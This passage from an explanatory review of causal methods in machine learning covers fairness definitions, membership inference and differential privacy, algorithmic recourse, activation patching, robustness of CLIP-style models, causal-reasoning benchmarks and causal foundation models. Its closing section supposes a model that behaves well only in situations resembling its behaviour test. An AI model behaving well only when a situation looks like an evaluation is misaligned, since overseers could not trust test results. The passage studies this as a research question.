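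The lottery doesn't leave everyone worse off, since it gives low scorers in the advantaged group a 50% chance of admission and the second rule gives them none. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake might also accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for a non-causal rule that equalises error rates between groups, so the objection isn't specific to causal definitions. They recommend choosing policies by their expected consequences, which still requires causal estimates, such as the effect of admission on a student's chance of graduating.

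### Privacy and membership attacks

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on the records of HIV patients, a correct guess could reveal a diagnosis. Many attacks rely on models' tendency to make predictions with higher confidence for cases they were trained on.

The standard defence, *differential privacy*, adds noise to training so that no single record matters much. A training procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

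P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. Adding more noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less accurate. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019) prove in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* that the same amount of noise protects a model built on causal parents at least as well as one built on all the inputs. They assume, among other things, that every parent is known and recorded and that the outcome's relation to its parents never changes.

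They also attacked trained models. The tabular data was simulated from known causal graphs. The images were the coloured digits described earlier, and the causal method for them was invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Where the non-members came from | Attack accuracy, ordinary model | Attack accuracy, causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training, over 10,000 cases | about 50% | about 50% |
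| Shifted distribution, 50,000 cases | up to 80% | below 60% |
| Coloured digits with the colours mostly reversed | 66% | 53% |

Mistakes in the graph weakened the protection. On one data set, attack accuracy was 50% for a model that used only the two true causes, 52% when one non-causal input was added, and 61% when two were added. It was 76% for a neural network that used all the inputs.

The first row of the table suggests a less favourable reading. With enough data, the attacks beat guessing only when the non-members came from a different distribution. An attacker can then succeed by recognising the distribution, without detecting any trace of an individual record. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in the training data, measured as the average difference in the attack's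 score for that record when it is included and when it is not. Comparing members with non-members from a different distribution confounds this effect with distribution shift. The cleanest way to measure it is to include records at random and retrain the model each time.

By that standard, the shifted tests may mainly show that ordinary models behave differently on unfamiliar data. That is a failure of robustness, and it would not help an attacker tell which of a hospital's own patients were in the training set.

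A follow-up, *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021), found that models with higher accuracy in new environments were not always harder to attack. On rotated images of digits and clothing, attacks were less successful against models that had learned more of the stable features. These attacks also compared cases from the training environments with cases from new ones, so the same doubt applies. The theorem about differential privacy does not depend on these comparisons, but it requires the developer to know all the causes.

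### Advice that works

The case for causal knowledge is stronger when people want to know how to change a decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a bank that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000, which is $25,000 too low, and is refused. A common kind of explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. Here that would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to savings, which would add another $15,000 to the score. The applicant would then need a salary of only $85,000.

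Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. A model of rice yields might favour higher ground, but moving a paddy uphill also makes it colder, so the predicted yield might not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended inputs is generally guaranteed to produce the promised result only if those inputs do not affect any others. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports later work showing that, in other cases, a guarantee requires the full causal model, with its equations, while the causal graph alone supports advice that works with high probability.

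Advice can be bad even if it gets a loan approved. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement, meaning a change in the real outcome that the model predicts. Opening unnecessary credit card accounts might raise an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay. Suppose 90% of applicants above the bank's threshold repay, compared with 60% of those just below it. If the second group opens new accounts and crosses the threshold, still only 60% of them will repay.

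The advice has then caused a distribution shift of its own. When the bank retrains its model on the new applicants, the accounts may count for less and the advice may stop working. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle for linear scores. If the cost of an action rises with the square of its size, every applicant's best action is

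a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w,

where w contains the model's weights, G describes how a change in one input spreads to the others, C contains the costs, and κ measures how strongly people respond. They prove that, under standard conditions on the loss and the data, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if κ is small enough. A stable model is one that retraining would reproduce after people have responded to it. Stability alone does not make the advice useful, so the bank still has to know which actions improve repayment.

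### Testing an explanation inside the network

An explanation can also concern how the model itself works. For example, a researcher might suspect that one component of a neural network carries information about the colour of a digit. Finding that the component's activity differs between red and green digits would not show that the network uses it. The previous section mentioned tests that change a network's internal activity. One of them is *activation patching*, an auditing method that Binkyte and colleagues recommend:

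1. Run the network on a red 3 and on a green 3, and record the component's activity each time.
2. Run it on the red 3 again, but replace the component's activity with the activity recorded for the green 3.
3. Compare the output with the network's usual outputs for the two pictures.

If the output changes to the one for the green 3, the component carries information that the network uses to distinguish the two pictures. If it does not, the network may not use the component, or another component may carry the same information.

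This setting suits causal inference unusually well, because the researcher knows how the components are connected and can repeat the experiment at will. Interpreting the results is harder, because a component may represent several things at once, and replacing its activity could change more than the colour. Researchers have to try many pairs of pictures before they can reasonably say that the component represents colour.

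### Who supplies the graph?

Outside a network, someone has to draw the graph, and their choices can determine the conclusion. In the hospital simulation, the path from age to readmission through the laboratory result counted as legitimate. If older patients had worse results because doctors had neglected them, some people would call that path unfair too. Data can help establish whether the path exists, but not whether a decision should depend on it. Binkyte and colleagues accept this, and argue that a graph at least makes the disagreement visible. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the same case for causal definitions of fairness.

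Some of the factual assumptions are also impossible to test. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness requires someone to choose which alternative worlds to consider. It isn't obvious what would have to differ for a person to have been of another race. Experimenters can change the name on a job application, but that changes only the employer's perception of the applicant's race.

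The college example shows how much can depend on such a choice. Suppose scores in one group are 10 points lower on average and otherwise follow the same distribution. If a change of race would shift every applicant's score by exactly 10 points, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the threshold 10 points lower for that group, as Nilforoshan and colleagues note. If instead a change of race would reshuffle applicants' scores within the new group's distribution, only a lottery satisfies it. Both accounts predict the same scores in each group, and no experiment could tell them apart, because nobody can observe the same applicant growing up in both groups. The insurance example gave a neat answer because it assumed a constant shift.

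*The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (Loftus, 2024) responds to objections like these. Loftus, who co-invented counterfactual fairness, argues that critics hold causal models to a higher standard than predictive ones. If "race" is a poorly measured category, for instance, that is a problem for any model that uses it. And people often draw causal conclusions from predictive models anyway. Loftus cites a review of observational studies in four leading medical journals in 2010. It found that 56% of the studies recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm the result.

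Loftus adds that a causal model can be tested in more ways than a purely predictive one. If an experiment changes X and Y stays the same, the result counts against the claim that X causes Y, but not against a model that only predicts Y from X. He also argues that models should be judged by their usefulness for a purpose, as engineers use classical mechanics to design cars even though it is not exactly true. He concedes that researchers should be cautious about any assumption that no experiment can test, and about everything they build on it.

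This is a good defence of causal models for advice. The bank can check whether people who get raises save more, and whether those who follow its advice repay their loans. Advice from a rough model that passes these checks is better than advice that assumes every input can change separately. The defence is weaker for counterfactual fairness, because no one can measure how far a model of counterfactual test scores is from the truth, whereas engineers know that classical mechanics is accurate enough at the speed of a car. Stating the assumption shows the college what its policy depends on, but gives it no reason to prefer the threshold to the lottery.

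A developer can at least repeat the analysis with every graph that informed people find plausible. If the analyses all lead to the same decision, the disagreement about the graph does not matter for that decision. Otherwise, as in the college example, the people responsible for the policy have to choose and defend their choice on other grounds.

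## Do large pretrained models need explicit causal methods?

Most of the predictors in earlier sections learned from a few hospitals, states or picture collections. A large pretrained model learns from hundreds of millions of images or much of the text on the web, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. The strongest case against explicit causal methods is that such broad data make them unnecessary. The web has pictures of cows on beaches, in snow and in cartoons, so the background no longer reliably predicts the label. Ordinary training (ERM) then encourages the model to rely on the cow's shape, even without a causal graph. If the training data include every condition the model will meet, it doesn't need to generalize to unfamiliar environments.

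Binkyte and colleagues reply that large models need causal reasoning as much as small ones. They argue that developers can build causal assumptions into large models implicitly, for example through the data. Suppose a developer swaps "he" for "she" in requests for recommendation letters and trains the model to write equivalent letters. The developer has then intervened on gender without drawing a causal graph.

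### What broad data did for image models

Much of the support for the scale view comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It classifies a new image by finding the description that fits best, such as "a photo of a dog". Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically lose 12 points of accuracy on a newer collection gathered in a similar way, while CLIP lost only six.

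*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of images, their distribution, the training captions, the test descriptions, and the loss function. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too (the "accuracy on the line" pattern), so the paper measures *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score.

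To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on this text and others on class labels for the same photographs. Both kinds were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP. The researchers then took 15 million Flickr photographs, a collection on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They trained a model on the images alone, then gave it labels for 11% of them, found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training. The test descriptions and the loss function had little effect, and earlier studies had found that discarding images at random does not change effective robustness. That left the distribution of the images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

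These experiments compared whole collections, so they do not show which property of the distribution matters. Varied images might teach a model to recognise a dog in any style, or the web might already contain the styles used in the tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted 200 million web images by style to separate these possibilities. It trained each CLIP model on 57 million images and removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

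| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and similar images | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Leaving out drawings caused about the same relative loss with training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from drawings in its training data.

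Training on a variety of styles still helps with a style that is missing from the training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained models on controlled mixtures of styles in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training mainly on photographs and 30.1% after adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches. It reached 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the tested objects, so variety closed less than half of the gap. Even the models trained on varied styles failed on quick doodles.

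More training data could also lower accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some kinds of object to the training data, accuracy on sketches of the other kinds fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the kinds it had seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Their first selection of sketches had apparently created a spurious correlation between style and object, and fixing it required knowing how the sketches had been selected.

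The best evidence for the scale view comes from images unlike anything on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people, but performance was uneven. One large model identified 99.8% of the undistorted images, 88.2% of those with a checkerboard of light and dark patches, and 24.6% of those partly covered by stickers. These distortions are also a case of covariate shift, because they change the image but not its correct label.

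Results from 2026 continue the trend. In *TuringViT* (2026), increasing the training data from 20 million to 850 million image–text pairs improved accuracy most on difficult photographs, with no sign of levelling off. Each model went through its data ten times, so models with more data also trained for longer. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that pretraining on many kinds of medical scan raised a score for outlining structures from 70.4 to 74.9 when the hospital and scanner changed. The share of the original score retained after the change rose only from 87.4% to 88.8%. By a rough calculation, three quarters of the gain came from better performance everywhere and one quarter from greater robustness.

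Tabular data pose a different problem, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes in different places. Zeng and colleagues hoped that a language model's general knowledge would make up for unrecorded variables. Among pairs of US states where one method clearly beat the rest, a small network using the language model's representation of each record, without training on the new state, was the best method 85% of the time for income but only 45% for public health insurance. Adding an encyclopedia's description of each state's economy to the fine-tuned version raised the insurance score by 1.4 points on average.

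A larger model or dataset cannot supply information that is missing from every data source. In the pneumonia example from an earlier section, hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hundred million such records would not show how those patients would have fared at home.

### How passive training can teach experimenting

As Pearl acknowledged after trying ChatGPT, text can report the results of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that a passive learner can learn how to find causes it has never read about.

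Suppose the training data show an expert who changes each variable in turn, watches what happens, and uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that imitates the expert can repeat this routine on an unfamiliar system. The results give it the information to work out the causes there, provided it can interpret them as the expert did.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal graph in each episode. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent, which was trained only to imitate experts, experimented on the variables, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. However, the agent had to intervene during the test,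 because observing the variables was not enough.

Explanations helped when the training data left the cause ambiguous. In another task, an agent had to pick the odd one out among several objects. The rewarded object in training differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When later tested with a different odd one out for each feature, agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, and those given explanations about texture chose by texture.

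A 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text could apply the same kind of strategy after four worked examples. It generalised to a feature that was never the correct one in those examples, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Although these experiments used small systems without feedback loops and demonstrations from near-perfect experts, they answer part of Pearl's argument. A language model could not tell from the clinic's old records whether bad sleep causes depression, but it could have learned to suggest an experiment that restores the sleep of randomly chosen patients. This is consistent with the theorem that a system needs causal knowledge to adapt to many changes, because the theorem allows that knowledge to come from any source.

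### Reciting causes or reasoning about them

Matej Zečević and colleagues countered in 2023 that language models may be "causal parrots". A model can correctly answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in so many texts, even if the model has no ability to work out causes. Researchers therefore try to separate knowledge from reasoning by renaming variables, removing information or inventing new problems.

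Many of these studies use CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question describes a causal graph and some probabilities. GPT-4 scored 62% in 2023. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

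They also found that the questions have predictable patterns. Many give the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment raises it. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the graph is. A random forest, a simple classifier, reached 87% using surface features of the text. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the graph and background from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

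In the invented drug example from an earlier section, treated patients survived more often than untreated ones, so a model using the shortcut would recommend the drug, even though giving it to everyone would have lowered survival. A good test of causal reasoning needs many cases like this, where the association and the causal effect point in opposite directions, but CLadder has few.

Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably learned these patterns from copies of the questions in their training data, though nobody outside the companies can check this. Four open models that had probably not seen the questions scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues also report that models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test. The deletions show that a high CLadder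 score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but they do not show that the models cannot reason about causes.

Renaming variables gives more direct evidence, though so far mostly about weaker models. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" with labels such as X₁ and left the graph and probabilities unchanged. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger open models lost 6.7 points on average. The small models lost 21 points on questions about vaccines, a subject with familiar causal claims. When the variables already had nonsense names, renaming them made almost no difference.

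These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and their accuracy was poor even with the original names. Accuracy fell more on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, but those drops are hard to interpret. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in these tests, and a person could not say what happens when an X₁ falls into an X₂ either.

*ACED-Bench* (2026) includes a similar check on a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed the answers to 360 questions about causal structure without collecting any evidence. It was right 45.3% of the time with meaningful names and 44.4% with anonymous ones, a difference well within sampling error. This shows that familiar names helped the model little when it guessed on this benchmark, but the check did not measure how well it reasons from evidence.

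Tests that require models to analyse data or explore an environment are harder to pass by recitation. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the time in one set of results and 90.4% in another, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In *CausalGame* (2026), where agents play games that require causal thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 over 14 measures but scored 32.0 and 27.7 on its two weakest. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, almost the same as the much smaller GPT-5 mini, so general ability did not reliably carry over to these games. Newer models have since replaced all three.

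### Networks trained on simulated causes

A *causal foundation model* applies large-scale pretraining to causal inference itself. It is a neural network that reads a table of data and estimates the effect of a treatment in a single pass, with no further training. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe how developers train one:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a large family, called the prior.
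2. Use it to simulate a table of records, each showing a person's characteristics, treatment and outcome.
3. Simulate interventions in the same model to find the true effect of the treatment.
4. Show the network the table, and adjust it to give the true effect a higher probability.

The last step minimises −log q(true effect | table), where q is the probability, or probability density, that the network assigns. After training on many simulated tables, the network approximates what a statistician would conclude by updating the prior on the data. Developers use simulation because real records never show the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment.

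The causal assumptions are in the prior. CausalPFN, one of the first of these models, learned from simulations that meet three conditions:

- The recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, so there are no hidden confounders.
- People of every kind have some chance of each treatment.
- One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and the treatment has only one version.

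Observational data cannot rule out hidden confounders. The CausalPFN paper proves that the model's estimates approach the true effect as the dataset grows only if the prior makes that effect identifiable.

Otherwise, the network's answer depends on its prior, as it would with the clinic's records. Getting everyone to sleep well would leave 20% of people depressed if sleep affects mood, and 50% if mood affects sleep. A network whose prior gives the two possibilities equal weight should keep giving each answer a 50% chance, however many records it reads. Its average estimate of 35% would be wrong in both cases. A network whose simulations included only the effect of sleep on mood would confidently answer 20%.

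Stith and colleagues compared three such models with conventional methods on data from a study of a US job-training programme. They used real characteristics but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The T-learner in the table is a conventional method that fits one predictor to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second prediction from the first.

| Method | Error in the average effect, larger data set | Error in the average effect, smaller data set | Median time |
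|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner, tuned | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |

CausalPFN was competitive and about 100 times faster. The other two pretrained models predicted effects close to zero, although they did about as well as some tuned conventional methods. CausalPFN's main assumption is that there is no hidden confounding. The simulated outcomes had none, so the comparison tested how well each method estimates an effect when that assumption is true, but it could not test whether the assumption is reasonable for real data.

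Stith and colleagues also describe studies in which some of these models gave biased estimates, apparently because their priors contained too little confounding. Another study found that CausalPFN's intervals contained the true effect too rarely, though the model may not have been calibrated first. Newer models let an analyst enter partial knowledge of the causal graph, which improves the estimates considerably. Others return a range when the data do not determine the effect. Pretraining therefore saves the analyst much of the estimation work, but someone still has to decide which causal models to simulate and whether the real problem resembles them.

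### Consistency and transfer

A model with a high average score on a test can still be unreliable on individual tasks. *CausalDS* also reports the share of tasks a model solved in all three tries. In the first set of results, this was 94.1% for GPT-6 and 70.6% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of tasks at least once. Clarke and colleagues report that deleting seemingly incidental words from some CLadder questions can change models' answers dramatically.

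A model can be inconsistent because it relies on spurious features or because it makes occasional random errors. If GPT-5.5 had succeeded 81% of the time on every task, with independent errors, it would have passed all three tries on 0.81³ ≈ 53% of tasks. Its failures were instead concentrated on certain tasks, which may contain something misleading or may be harder. A causal explanation should predict which change makes a model fail. Researchers could test it by changing one detail at a time, such as a variable's name or the order of the numbers, and comparing the errors with those from repeating the identical question.

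Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, raises the same problem of transfer. Suppose developers train one model on cases like those in a test of its behaviour, and it improves on the test but not elsewhere, while they train a second model on ethical advice to other people and on statements of the principles it should follow, and it improves both on the test and elsewhere.

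This result has a possible causal explanation. If every training case resembles the test, a model can learn to associate good behaviour with situations that look like the test, much as an image model associates cows with grass. Training on advice would break that association, and stated principles might indicate which features of a situation matter, as the explanations did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

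The scale view would explain the result equally well, as a benefit of more varied training data. Advice differs from the test cases in several ways, so on this evidence alone the causal account would mostly redescribe the finding. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding variety constant. One group of models would train on varied cases that all share an incidental feature, such as a fictional setting, and another on equally varied cases where only some have that feature. If only the second group behaved well when the feature was absent, the causal account would have predicted a difference that variety alone does not.
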